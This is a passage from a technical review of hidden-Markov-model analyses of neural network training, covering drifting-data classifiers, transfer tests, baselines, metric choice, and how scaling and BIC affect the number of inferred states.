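Singular entropy is calculated from the weights, so the weights do differ between the orderings. It is also closely related to two of the HMM's metrics. When the singular values of a matrix are fairly even, $H$ is approximately half the square of the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean. For the values 0.8 and 1.2, for example, both calculations give 0.020. But the 14 metrics combine the singular values of many matrices, so a change in the head can be hard to detect in them. If Elgaar and Amiri left the head out,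 as Hu and colleagues left out the embedding matrix, the metrics don't measure that change directly. Alternatively, the metrics may reflect the change, but the HMM may have a late state broad enough to include both kinds of run.

Refitting the HMM with the head's singular entropy as a fifteenth metric would help distinguish between these explanations. If the small shuffled models then had their own late state, the claim that reordering the data creates no new phases would hold only for the original 14 metrics.

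## Models trained on drifting data, and a test against equal-size segments

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) fitted an HMM to a sequence of separately trained classifiers, each for one time window of data, so the sequence follows the calendar instead of the optimiser's steps. The HMM receives a compressed version of the classifiers' weights instead of hand-picked metrics. A latent state is a stretch of calendar time whose data produced similar classifiers. Guan tested whether models transfer better within a state, and whether segments of equal length would do as well as the HMM's. Both tests would be just as useful for ordinary training runs.

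### From dated data to latent states

Fakeddit is a collection of Reddit posts, each with a title and an image, in six classes such as true content, satire and manipulated content. The Yelp dataset contains business reviews with one to five stars. Fakeddit clearly drifts, because in a preliminary experiment Guan's classifier had a macro F1 score of 0.737 when the training and test posts came from random dates, but 0.673 when the test posts came from a later period than the training posts. The F1 score of a class combines the fraction of the classifier's guesses for that class that are right with the fraction of the class's members that it finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

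Guan divided each dataset into windows with equal numbers of examples and trained ten classifiers per window, each with a different random seed. Pretrained networks with frozen weights turned the text and images into vectors, so training changed only a small network with one hidden layer.

| | Fakeddit | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2013 to October 2018 | May 2008 to February 2022 |
| Windows | 35 of 60 days | 56 of 90 days |
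| Examples per window | 9,495 | 12,801 |
| Weights and biases per classifier | 2.9 million | 0.2 million |
| Variance kept by three components | 11.47% | 11.10% |
| Latent states | 11 | 16, of which 15 occur |

Because hidden units have no fixed order across seeds, Guan described each unit by its incoming and outgoing weights, then reordered the units of each network to match an average network as closely as possible. Guan updated the average and the matching in turn until both stopped changing. The classifiers clustered by seed before this step, but afterwards they clustered by window and formed a path in time order.

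The clusters alone are weak evidence of drift, because Guan describes the matching only within each window. If the matched order differs between windows, classifiers will cluster by window even when the windows contain similar data. The path is better evidence, since arbitrary differences in order wouldn't produce a path.

Guan then used PCA to reduce each classifier to three numbers, scaled them, and averaged them over the ten seeds. The discarded 89% of the variance presumably includes a lot of variation between seeds, most of which the averaging would have removed anyway.

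The HMM can only stay in its current state or move to the next one, so it can't fork or return to an earlier state. The design comes from neuroscience. In *Discovering event structure in continuous narrative perception and memory*, Baldassano, Chen and colleagues (2017) used such a model to divide the brain activity of people watching a television episode into events.

Guan chose the number of states by BIC and checked it by fitting the HMM to nine seeds and scoring the tenth. But the tenth seed trained on the same windows, so this check can favour many short states if each window affects the weights consistently across seeds. The final Fakeddit model has 11 states, which last only about three windows on average, and 76 free parameters for 105 numbers. The number of states should therefore not be read as the number of regimes in the data.

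### Do models transfer better within a state?

If the states mark real regimes, a classifier should do better on other windows in its own state than on windows across a boundary. Guan tested every classifier on every other window. Some windows are easier than others for any classifier, so Guan subtracted the average score on each test window:

$$\tilde F_{ij} = F_{ij} - \frac{1}{W-1}\sum_{i' \neq j} F_{i'j}$$

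Here $F_{ij}$ is the macro F1 of classifiers trained on window $i$ and tested on window $j$, and $W$ is the number of windows. A positive centred score means a classifier did better than average on that test window.

| Centred F1 | Fakeddit | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Mean within a state | +0.0929 | +0.0170 |
| Mean across a boundary | −0.0162 | −0.0014 |
| Gap | 0.1092 | 0.0184 |
| Gap at equal time lag | 0.0270 | 0.0056 |
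| Gap at equal time lag, after removing the effect of class divergence | 0.0272 | 0.0054 |

The first gap is hard to interpret because windows in the same state are also close in time. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports that language models finetuned on text from one year lose performance roughly linearly as the test year gets further from the training year, and that the weight changes from finetuning on two different years are less alike when the years are further apart. A gradual decline like this would produce a gap for any set of contiguous segments.

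Guan therefore compared pairs of windows that are equally far apart. If $g_d$ is the gap among pairs $d$ windows apart, and $m_d$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of such pairs within and across states, the controlled gap is a weighted average of the gaps at each lag:

$$T = \frac{1}{H}\sum_d h_d\, g_d, \qquad H = \sum_d h_d$$

The weight $h_d$ is the harmonic mean of $m_d$ and $n_d$, which is small when either group has few pairs. This control removes about 75% of the gap on Fakeddit and 70% on Yelp. The remaining gap is positive, and Guan reports p-values of 0.0001 or less. Those are probably too small, because the test shuffles the "within" and "across" labels as if the pairs were independent, but one unusual window affects every pair that includes it.

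### Is it just the mix of classes?

The states could also be an indirect way of finding periods with a stable mix of classes. Guan measured the difference in class mix between two windows by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. On Fakeddit it averaged 0.0119 between windows in the same state and 0.1053 between windows in different states. It also predicted transfer between states better than distance in the compressed weight space did, with a rank correlation of −0.878 compared with −0.617. On Yelp the correlations were −0.407 for the divergence and −0.285 for the distance.

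Guan concludes that the states follow the class mix more closely than the weight geometry used to find them. But none of these comparisons controls for time lag, and the last two rows of the table suggest that the lag explains most of the match. To get the last row, Guan fitted a linear model of transfer on class divergence and lag, and computed the controlled gap of what was left over. The lag is the same for all pairs in each comparison, so its term cancels:

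$$T(\text{residual}) = T(\tilde F) - b\,T(\text{divergence})$$

where $b$ is the coefficient of class divergence. For Fakeddit, $T$ changed only from 0.0270 to 0.0272. With $b$ around −0.29, its value in Guan's closely related combined model, the within–across difference in class divergence is less than about 0.001 at equal lag, compared with 0.0935 over all pairs. Windows in the same state have a similar class mix because they are close in time, and the state adds almost nothing to that.

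This weakens the claim that the boundaries follow shifts in the class mix, but it supports Guan's other claim, that the states carry information about transfer beyond the class mix. The second claim is less secure on Yelp, where sharing a state had a coefficient of −0.0003 when Guan put state, lag and divergence into one linear model. That result is significant (p = 0.0234) only because the shuffled coefficients were even lower. The gap of 0.0054 at equal lag is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the effect of lag being linear.

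Some of the Fakeddit gap may have a simpler explanation. One class, imposter content, doesn't appear before window 14, so earlier classifiers can't learn it. Macro F1 averages over the six classes, so always missing one can lower it by up to a sixth on later windows. If later classifiers reach an F1 of 0.6 on imposter content, the earlier ones lose 0.10 in macro F1, about as much as the whole gap. Repeating the test without this class would show how much of the gap it explains.

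### Equal-size segments

Guan's baseline doesn't use the weights. It divides the timeline into nearly equal segments, with as many segments as the HMM has visited states. Its gap is 0.1041 on Fakeddit, or 95% of the HMM's, and 0.0167 on Yelp, or 91%. So most of the headline gap doesn't depend on the HMM.

Guan reports that the HMM's lead over equal-size segments is significant on both datasets (p < 0.0001), but the test doesn't establish this. It randomly reassigns windows to states, computes the gap for each random grouping and subtracts the gap for equal-size segments, which is the same every time. Subtracting the same number from the real and shuffled results can't affect the p-value, so the HMM would have looked just as significant if it had lost to the equal-size segments. The random groups are also scattered over the timeline, and almost any contiguous segments would beat them.

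The Fakeddit lead is only 0.0051, so an apparent error in the scores could also matter. Centred scores must average zero over all pairs. Yelp's do, but the published means for Fakeddit imply an average of about −0.006. A constant error would cancel out of the gap, but one that varied between test windows might not.

On the other hand, the comparison puts the HMM at a disadvantage. Its segments vary in length, and the longer ones contain more pairs of distant windows, which tend to transfer less well. We can work out the numbers of pairs from the published totals:

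| | Fakeddit, HMM | Fakeddit, equal-size | Yelp, HMM | Yelp, equal-size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.1092 | 0.1041 | 0.0184 | 0.0167 |
| Neighbouring windows in one segment | 24 | 24 | 41 | 41 |
| More distant windows in one segment | 33 | 15 | 73 | 37 |

The HMM has the larger gap even though it has about twice as many distant pairs. Guan also plots both sets of segments by lag and describes the equal-size advantage on Fakeddit as weaker, but gives no lag-controlled figure for it, which would be the most informative addition to the study.

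Baldassano and colleagues used a better null model for their brain data. They shuffled the order of the events but kept each event's duration, so the random segments were contiguous and had the same lengths as the real ones. They also compared only moments a fixed time apart, in a viewer left out of the fit. With Guan's data, this shuffle would keep the same number of pairs at every lag and change only where the boundaries fall.

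In Guan's interpretation, a few large shifts dominate each timeline, almost any contiguous division will catch them, and the HMM refines where the boundaries go. This is possible, because three large shifts could fall inside at most three of the 11 equal segments, leaving at least eight with none. But equal segments would also do well under steady drift, and the pooled gaps are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

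Guan also acknowledges that real systems usually accumulate data, whereas each of these classifiers saw a single window, and that the HMM can't represent a regime that returns, such as a seasonal pattern in reviews. Another acknowledged limit is that the alignment leaves some arbitrary differences in the weights. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the Fakeddit classifier's output unchanged. Guan suggests that these differences may be why weight distance predicts transfer poorly. The scaling may contribute too, because it gives the third component as much influence on distance as the first, although the first holds five or six times as much variance.

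### The same tests on a single training run

Guan believes the transfer test is new for latent-state models of neural networks. No study seems to have run either test on states inferred from a single training run. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) does related work on grokking runs, but it groups checkpoints by a grid of weight norm and training loss.

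The transfer test needs some changes, because the checkpoints of an ordinary run all learn from the same shuffled data, with no separate windows to test them on. One substitute is the loss barrier, which *AlphaWiSE* (2026) uses to measure whether two checkpoints are compatible. For checkpoints $w_i$ and $w_j$ with loss $L$, it is

$$B_{ij} = \max_{0 \le a \le 1}\Big[L\big((1-a)w_i + a w_j\big) - (1-a)L(w_i) - a L(w_j)\Big]$$

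The loss barrier between two checkpoints is the most that the loss of a blend of the two networks exceeds the same blend of their losses. If the losses are 2.0 and 1.0, their average is 1.5, so a halfway network with a loss of 1.8 means the barrier is at least 0.3. Checkpoints from one run need no alignment, since their hidden units already correspond. If a state boundary marks a real reorganisation of the network, barriers should be higher across it than between checkpoints equally far apart in training within a state. The pairs should also match in the distance between their weights, because weights move faster at some points in training than at others.

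One could also test whether a component found in one checkpoint works in another. *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (2026) does this for video models, using six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 100,000. It maps internal directions selected at one checkpoint into another checkpoint of the same run and measures how often they still have the intended effect. A table of these scores for every pair of checkpoints could replace Guan's transfer scores.

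Elgaar and Amiri's sorted runs are closest to Guan's setting, because the text changes during training. A researcher could measure every checkpoint's loss on the text from every stage. Later checkpoints are generally better and have already been trained on the earlier text, so the researcher would have to subtract each checkpoint's average loss as well as the average loss on each text.

The equal-size baseline is easier to carry over. A Pythia run with 154 checkpoints and five states would have four segments of 31 checkpoints and one of 30. If a run returns to a state, each uninterrupted stretch should count as its own segment. Shuffling the order of the segments, as Baldassano and colleagues did, is less useful with so few segments. Five segments have only 120 possible orders, so a single run can't give a p-value below about 0.008. The 14M PolyPythias runs would be especially hard to test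 this way. Their states after the first have nearly equal durations, so many shuffled boundaries would land close to the real ones. Pooling the ten seeds would help only a little, since their boundaries fall at almost the same steps.

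## How the states depend on the choice of metrics

An HMM can separate two checkpoints only if at least one of its metrics differs between them. The maps for grokking, image classification and language models all use the same 14 weight metrics, and Elgaar and Amiri adapted the code that Hu and colleagues used to compute them. Agreement between these studies therefore can't show that the metrics were a good choice. The only published comparison of different metrics is a baseline table in which Hu and colleagues replaced the 14 metrics with one.

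### One metric instead of 14

Hu and colleagues fitted a second HMM to the $L_2$ norm alone. They chose this metric because it was among the most important in all their settings and earlier studies had linked it to grokking. They again used BIC to select the number of states.

| Setup | States, 14 metrics | States, $L_2$ only | BIC, 14 metrics | BIC, $L_2$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 15 | −5,724 | −14,070 |
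| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 5 | 759.9 | 166.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 10 | −124,400 | −1,851 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | 15 | −59,080 | −1,432 |
| Sparse parity | 6 | 13 | −49,530 | −2,965 |
| MNIST | 6 | 11 | −101,200 | −1,064 |

The $L_2$-only HMM uses between 1.7 and 3 times as many states as the 14-metric HMM. As with k-means, Hu and colleagues count the extra states against it because they are harder to interpret. They also warn that BIC values aren't comparable across models. The $L_2$-only HMM predicts one number per checkpoint and the other predicts 14, so their likelihoods describe different data. BIC therefore can't show which of the two is better, even though it favours the $L_2$-only HMM in both modular-addition setups and the 14-metric HMM in all the others.

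To compare the models fairly, a researcher could score both on the held-out $L_2$ norms, keeping only the $L_2$ entries of the larger HMM's means and covariances when running the forward algorithm. The difference in likelihood would show how much worse the larger HMM describes the norm because its states must also describe the other metrics. Hu and colleagues don't publish the $L_2$-only maps, so one can't tell whether each of the 15 states falls within one of the original six or overlaps several.

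### How much of the gap comes from the penalty

With full covariance matrices, a seventh state adds 132 parameters to a model of 14 metrics but only 15 to a model of one. The log-likelihood must therefore increase almost nine times as much with 14 metrics for BIC to favor the seventh state.

The penalty alone wouldn't guarantee fewer states. If each of the 14 metrics gave independent, equally strong evidence for a seventh state, the gain from adding it would be 14 times as large as with one metric and would outweigh the penalty. Fewer states result when the metrics move together, because all 14 then support hardly more states than one metric does.

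Suppose that 40 runs have 100 checkpoints each and that every metric rises in a straight line, with very little noise. Cutting the line into $K$ equal pieces makes the standard deviation within each piece proportional to $1/K$. One more piece then raises the log-likelihood by

$$4000 \ln\frac{K+1}{K}$$

less a small cost for the extra transitions. With full covariances, this gain is the same for one metric as for 14, since the metrics trace a single line. BIC would choose 18 states for the $L_2$ norm and six for all 14 metrics. The published counts for modular addition are 15 and six, yet the lines in this example have no stages at all. So the smaller number of states isn't evidence that the larger set of metrics has found a simpler structure in training.

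Hu and colleagues don't state whether they used full or diagonal covariances, but the same calculation offers some evidence. With diagonal matrices, a seventh state would add 41 parameters, less than three times as many as with one metric. But a diagonal HMM's likelihood would count the shared movement once per metric, so the selected multi-metric HMM should have had more states than the $L_2$-only HMM. It had fewer in all six setups, which makes full matrices more likely for the published maps, whatever the later software example uses.

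### Several votes for weight size

Multiplying every weight and bias by the same number changes 12 of the 14 metrics, all except the ratios $L_1/L_2$ and trace$/\lambda_{\max}$. The means, medians and trace are usually close to zero and can change for other reasons, so the main measures of size are $L_1$, $L_2$, $\sigma(w)$, $\lambda_{\max}$, $\mu(\lambda)$ and $\sigma(\lambda)$.

The arrow labels on the CIFAR-100 map in Hu and colleagues' published version show the overlap. From state 3 to state 2, for example, the three labelled metrics rise by 0.80, 0.82 and 0.77 standard deviations. Every metric named on the map's arrows is one of the six measures of size, so a reader who treated the three metrics in each label as separate findings would count the growth of the weights three times.

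How much this affects the states depends on the covariances. In the earlier worked example, a value of 1.2 was 1.49 times as likely in the high state as in the low one, which gives the high state a probability of 0.60 if the two are otherwise equally likely. With five copies of the metric, an HMM with diagonal covariances raises that ratio to the fifth power, which increases the probability to 0.88 even though the copies add no information.

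A full matrix mostly prevents this. If $m$ metrics make the same move between two states, and each pair has correlation $r$ within a state, together they count as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent metrics. Five metrics with a correlation of 0.9 count as only 1.09.

But a full covariance matrix is sensitive to small differences between near-duplicate metrics. If two metrics each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.14. A change of 0.5 in that difference is then a move of about 3.5 standard deviations, and the HMM may start a new state. Adding a redundant metric can therefore change the states with either kind of matrix, because a diagonal matrix counts the same large movement more than once and a full matrix magnifies a small one.

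### When weight size changes but the function doesn't

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its input doubles its output. Take a tiny network with one such unit:

$$y = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$$

With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the sum of squared weights is 2. If we double $w_1$ and halve $w_2$, the network gives the same output for every $x$, but the sum becomes $4 + 0.25 = 4.25$. The same rescaling works for whole layers if any bias in the first layer also doubles. It changes the norms and singular values but not $L_1/L_2$, which is a ratio within each matrix.

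Training can move weights in this way. If the loss depends only on the product $w_1 w_2$, weight decay pushes the weights towards the pair with that product and the smallest sum of squares. It would push 2 and 0.5 towards 1 and 1, and the sum of squares would fall from 4.25 to 2 without changing the outputs. An HMM could record the fall as a transition. Plain gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay wouldn't cause this fall, because it changes $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ at the same rate and keeps their difference fixed. Hu and colleagues used strong weight decay for modular addition and both image tasks, so the weights could have moved this way in those runs.

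Batch normalisation makes the size of a layer's weights even less informative about the function. It almost completely cancels the scale of the weights before it, so the loss satisfies $L(cw) = L(w)$ for any positive number $c$. Two consequences follow:

$$w \cdot \nabla L(w) = 0, \qquad \nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w)$$

By the first equation, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and no weight decay therefore always makes them longer:

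$$\lVert w - \eta \nabla L\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta^2 \lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

Doubling the weights of a batch-normalised layer halves the gradient, so each step is a quarter as large relative to the weights. The norm of the weights therefore controls how fast the layer can change, although it doesn't affect what the layer currently computes. Hu and colleagues refer to this effect when they cite Arora, Li and Lyu (2019) on how batch normalisation automatically tunes the learning rate.

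In such a layer, the norm partly reflects how many steps the optimiser has taken and how large the gradients were. This could explain why the norms rise so evenly in the ordinary ResNet18, which has batch normalisation, and why its states seem to divide training into equal periods. Those runs used AdamW with weight decay, so the equations apply only approximately. The original modular-addition transformer has no normalisation, so changing the size of its weights can change its outputs. The same metric on an arrow can therefore measure different things in two maps.

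### Forks that depend on one or two metrics

The published changes give some idea of which forks would survive without certain metrics. For the five BERT runs, Hu and colleagues listed three metrics for each branch in August 2023:

| Transition | Runs | Median weight | Average weight | $\lambda_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 0 | 2 | +1.69 | +1.70 | +1.14 |
| 2 → 3 | 3 | −1.33 | −1.30 | +1.11 |

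The largest singular value rises almost equally on both branches. Of the listed metrics, only the median and average weight differ between the branches, and these two are nearly duplicates. Without them, the fork might disappear, although a difference in one of the 11 unlisted metrics could preserve it.

The fast route of the altered ResNet18 depends to a similar degree on a single metric, $L_1/L_2$, which falls sharply there while the $L_2$ norm barely changes. An HMM trained only on the $L_2$ norm might still detect the slow route, where the norm rises, but it would probably keep the fast runs in their starting state for longer.

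Modular addition should be more robust, because the four states on its featured routes have mean $L_2$ norms far enough apart that the norm alone can distinguish most of them.

### Loss, gradients and activations as inputs

Losses can also serve as inputs, in place of weight metrics. The 2025 tutorial for ICLR, which used an HMM on weight metrics to find three phases in a modular-addition run, also analyzes losses from the same run. At each checkpoint of the run's 500 epochs, the authors computed the loss on every example in a fixed part of the validation set, then used PCA to reduce these lists of losses to a few components. The run's path in the space of these components changes direction exactly when the validation loss drops sharply.

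Hu, Jain and colleagues note that one could also fit an HMM to the losses, but they don't do it. One advantage of using losses is that rescaling a ReLU layer or reordering its neurons can't affect them. However, if the input is the overall loss, we learn nothing new from a state boundary at a drop in the loss. It would be more useful to fit one HMM to weights and another to losses and see whether their boundaries coincide.

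Separate losses for different kinds of examples could also show changes that the average hides. If a network learns 100 groups of examples of equal size at 100 different times, each breakthrough lowers the average by about 1% of the total drop, and the curve looks smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) looks for these breakthroughs by clustering the loss curves of individual examples. It also splits each change in loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space, because one group of examples can depend on several skills learned at different times.

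An HMM couldn't use 100 such curves directly, because with full covariances each state would need 5,150 parameters for its mean and covariance alone. Reducing the curves to three components with PCA would cut this to nine. A sensible pipeline would therefore combine the two halves of the tutorial by running PCA before fitting the HMM.

Gradients add information about the direction in which the weights are moving. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists metrics that could serve as inputs, including the change in the gradient norm between steps and the cosine between a layer's gradient and its weights. The cosine would be useful for studying grokking, because Prieto and colleagues found that, without weight decay, updates can come to point mostly along the existing weights. The gradient then points in almost the opposite direction, and the cosine approaches −1. An HMM with this metric might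 assign that period its own state, which it couldn't easily do from the norm alone.

The same list includes the effective rank of a weight matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

A matrix with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2, while one with singular values of 3 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.6. Doubling every entry of the matrix or reordering its neurons doesn't change the effective rank, so effective rank would be a good replacement for some of the six measures of size.

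Curvature can be used to check whether an HMM detects a known phase change. *Leap+Verify* (2026), a paper on speeding up training by predicting future weights, describes earlier work on two phases of full-batch gradient descent. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives) first rises to 2 divided by the learning rate and then oscillates around that value. An HMM fitted to this eigenvalue should place a state boundary near the end of the rise. One could then test whether an HMM fitted to the 14 weight metrics places a boundary at the same point. Hessian calculations take a lot of compute, so this would be easiest to try on small networks.

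Activations, the signals inside a network as it processes an input, are closer to what the network computes than its weights are, but they don't guarantee a useful signal. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) studied networks that learn without labels and found that in some runs the loss kept improving while the network's representation became less readable by the paper's measure. It tested every signal with three standard methods for detecting sudden changes. Even the best combinations of signal and method, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs in only nine of 26 declines, and they also gave false alarms. Choosing the checkpoint with the best loss, or the best value of RankMe, a score based on the representation, gave a median readability 0.21 below the best available, and taking the final checkpoint was just as good. An HMM fitted to those signals could easily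 miss the decline too.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an HMM fitted to losses, gradients or activations recorded over a training run. Guan mentions an earlier HMM of activations by Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), but it models a trained network processing inputs, so its states do not describe training.

### A metric-removal test

No study found so far has dropped the metrics one at a time and measured how much the states change. The test would need no new training runs if the metrics were saved. A researcher would refit the HMM without one metric, label the same held-out runs, and compare the new labels with the old ones.

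The adjusted Rand index can compare them without relying on the arbitrary state numbers, because it looks at pairs of checkpoints. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share a state under both labellings, $S_A$ and $S_B$ the numbers that share a state under each one, and $P$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac12(S_A + S_B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{S_A S_B}{P}$$

where $E$ is the value of $S$ expected if the labels were shuffled. Identical divisions score 1 and shuffled labels score 0 on average. For the labels 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, we have $S = 2$, $S_A = 3$, $S_B = 4$ and $P = 15$. That gives $E = 0.8$ and an index of 0.44, so moving one checkpoint matters a lot in a very short run.

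The adjusted Rand index can be fairly high for two labellings of a training run that share no boundaries, because neighbouring checkpoints usually stay together wherever the cuts fall. For example, if one labelling cuts 300 checkpoints into five equal segments and another cuts them into four equal segments, the index is 0.57. The index can also be low when one labelling only subdivides the other's segments. If the second labelling instead splits each of the five segments into three equal parts, it keeps every original boundary, but the index is only 0.43. Researchers should therefore keep the number of states fixed and also report how far each boundary moves.

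The baseline for this comparison should be an HMM whose only metric is the checkpoint number, so that its states are intervals of training time. If these states match the original states as closely as the states from the reduced set of metrics do, the reduced set's agreement with the original may reflect little more than the passage of time.

Before attributing a change in the states to a missing metric, the researcher should also measure how much the states vary with Baum–Welch's initial guess. *Two dissociable axes of brain hierarchical dynamics track universal and population-specific effects* (2026) provides a precedent from neuroscience. It fitted HMMs with three to seven states from five random starts each, then chose five states partly based on how consistent the labels were, measured by Hamming distance (the number of positions where two sequences differ). The final model was the best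 of 30 further starts.

Removing metrics one at a time can hide the importance of $L_2$, because $L_1$ can stand in for it. The researcher should also remove whole groups, such as the six measures of size, the three bias metrics, or the mean and median weight together. Fitting the model to each group alone would also help. If the size metrics alone reproduced the full map, the other eight metrics would add little to it.

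When a training map forks, it matters more that HMMs trained on different metrics agree on which runs take each branch than on the exact step at which the runs change state. The 40 original modular-addition runs are a good first case, since four of them took much longer to generalise after entering state 5. If those four still separate from the rest when the HMM receives only $L_1/L_2$ and the bias metrics, they must differ in more than weight size. If they separate only when the size metrics are included, the next step would be to examine the raw norms, because scaling each run by its own standard deviation could have exaggerated the difference.

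## How the states depend on scaling, state count and the model's assumptions

The same 14 metrics from the same runs can produce different maps, depending on how researchers scale the metrics, which checkpoints they keep and how many states they allow. The HMM's own assumptions also affect the result. We can fit an HMM to a run with no stages to see how much the method alone contributes.

### States in a straight line

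Take one metric that rises in a straight line over 1,000 checkpoints, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. As in the comparison of one metric with 14, the best fit with $K$ states cuts the line into $K$ equal blocks, each with a standard deviation of $1/K$. For $n$ values with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best Gaussian has a log-likelihood of $-n \ln \sigma$ minus a fixed amount per value. The total is therefore $1000 \ln K$ plus a constant, and one more state raises it by

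$$1000 \ln\frac{K+1}{K}$$

The transitions offset a little of this gain, because each boundary lowers the log-likelihood by about $1 + \ln(1000/K)$. With one metric, an extra state also adds $2K + 3$ parameters, so it improves BIC only if the log-likelihood rises by more than $(2K+3)\ln(1000)/2$.

| Number of states | Gain from narrower blocks | Gain after transition costs | Gain BIC requires |
|---|---|---|---|
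| 1 → 2 | 693 | 686 | 17 |
| 5 → 6 | 182 | 177 | 45 |
| 10 → 11 | 95 | 91 | 79 |
| 11 → 12 | 87 | 82 | 86 |
| 12 → 13 | 80 | 76 | 93 |

BIC selects 11 states, or 12 if we ignore the transition terms, although all parts of the line are alike. The HMM treats neighbouring checkpoints as independent, so the smooth drift greatly increases the apparent evidence for new states.

The number of states depends mostly on how many checkpoints there are. For a straight line with $n$ checkpoints, BIC stops at about

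$$K \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln n}}$$

again ignoring transition costs. That is 12 states for 1,000 checkpoints, 16 for 2,000 and 33 for 10,000.

Most of the BIC penalty here comes from parameters for transitions that never occur. In an HMM that can't skip or revisit states, like the one Guan used, each extra state adds only three parameters for one metric, and BIC would select more than 70 states for the same line.

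Measurement noise lowers these numbers, because the blocks can't get narrower than the noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\tau$, the variance within a block is about $1/K^2 + \tau^2$. The same calculation then gives seven states when the noise is a fifth as large as the metric's own spread, and four when it is half as large. Real weight norms usually change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, so noise may not reduce the number of states much.

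A different fitting method wouldn't solve the problem either, because a straight line has no correct number of states to find. *Learning an HMM using VI and EM over a set of Gaussian sequences*, an example for the Python library hmmlearn, uses data that do have a correct number. On those data, variational inference selects the correct number, while expectation–maximisation, the family of methods that includes Baum–Welch, selects as many states as possible when likelihood is the only criterion.

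### What linear maps and forks can show

As with the image classifiers, steady drift is enough to make a training map linear, so a linear map is not evidence that training has phases. A fork is harder to explain by drift, because runs that follow the same line can't go to opposite sides of it. But a run can skip a state by passing through it quickly. On the modular-addition map, the mean $L_2$ norm of state 2 lies between those of states 1 and 3. The two runs that went directly from state 1 to state 3 may have followed nearly the same course as the 34 usual runs, but too fast to leave enough checkpoints in the middle. Speed doesn't explain the four runs that entered state 5, because their norm fell below its final level and then rose.

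Forks can also appear without phases if a metric randomly drifts up in some runs and down in others. The fork in the five BERT runs, which involves a tiny movement of the average weight, might have arisen this way. A fork is good evidence that runs differ, but each branch isn't necessarily a distinct stage of learning.

### The k-means baseline ignores time

K-means can't use the order of the checkpoints, as the 2025 ICLR tutorial points out. When Hu and colleagues compared it with the HMM, its best BIC was mostly at 16 clusters, apparently the maximum they tried, and they count the extra clusters against it. However, k-means has no likelihood, so its BIC depends on the probability model they attached to it, which they don't specify. If 16 was the maximum, they also didn't find the minimum BIC in those cases. The same problem seems to occur in the PyPI example for their later software, which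 tries up to eight states and then continues with eight as the best model.

A Gaussian mixture is a fairer baseline than k-means, but on the straight line it would give a misleading result. A mixture chooses a component anew at every checkpoint, which lowers the log-likelihood by $\ln K$ each time when the components are equally common. For $K$ equal blocks, the total reduction is $1000 \ln K$, which exactly cancels the gain from the narrower blocks. Letting the components overlap helps a little, but the total improvement over a single Gaussian is at most about 180, unless components collapse onto individual values. The HMM's log-likelihood is reduced mainly when it changes state, so with 12 states it gains about 2,400.

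An HMM would beat a mixture by a wide margin even on a run with no phases, because neighbouring checkpoints are alike, so the margin is not evidence of phases. A more demanding baseline would be a model of smooth drift, such as a straight or curved trend plus noise. A researcher could fit this model to the real runs, simulate new runs from it, and fit HMMs to those. If the simulated runs produced about as many states, with boundaries in about the same places, smooth drift would be enough to explain the original states.

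### Scaling within a run or across seeds

Hu and colleagues scale metrics within each run, which removes differences in level between runs but can also make runs look different before they diverge. Suppose a metric rises from 0 to 1 over the first 90 checkpoints of two runs. Over the next ten, it keeps rising at the same rate in the healthy run but jumps to 10 and stays there in the failed run. After scaling, the healthy run starts at −1.73 and the failed run at −0.51, although their first 90 checkpoints are the same. An HMM could give the runs different states from the beginning because the later failure changed the scale of the earlier values, and a reader might mistake this for an early warning.

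Van der Wal and colleagues write that they "standardise the statistics across seeds" for the PolyPythias, which could mean either of two calculations. They may have pooled all the checkpoints of a model size and used one mean and standard deviation for each metric, or they may have calculated a separate mean and standard deviation over the ten seeds at every step. The code they proposed for the Pythia repository doesn't show which they did, because its script computes the 14 metrics and saves them unscaled.

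The maps are better evidence, and they make it more plausible that the scaling pooled all steps than that it was separate for each step. With separate scaling, every metric would average exactly zero over the ten seeds at each step. All ten 160M runs leave state 0 at the same checkpoint, so state 0 would have a mean of zero on all 14 metrics. The other 160M states would have means close to zero, because the seeds move through them almost together. An HMM could hardly separate such states except by the correlations between metrics.

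Pooled scaling keeps differences in level between seeds. It also gives two runs the same scaled values while their raw metrics agree, so scaling can't make them appear to diverge early because one fails later. The early departure of the two abnormal 410M runs is therefore more credible than it would be if each run were scaled separately.

The disadvantage of pooled scaling is that an extreme run can hide changes in all the others. Suppose a metric rises from 0 to 1 in nine runs and from 0 to 10 in the tenth. With a pooled standard deviation, the rise in each of the nine normal runs spans only 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 if each run had its own scale. The HMM may then use most of its states on the tenth run. Something like this could have happened with the 410M models. Their labelled metrics change by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in the transitions found only in the abnormal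 runs, but by at most 0.5 in the transition that those runs miss. Refitting the HMM to the other eight runs, with their own pooled scale, would show how much detail the two abnormal runs had hidden.

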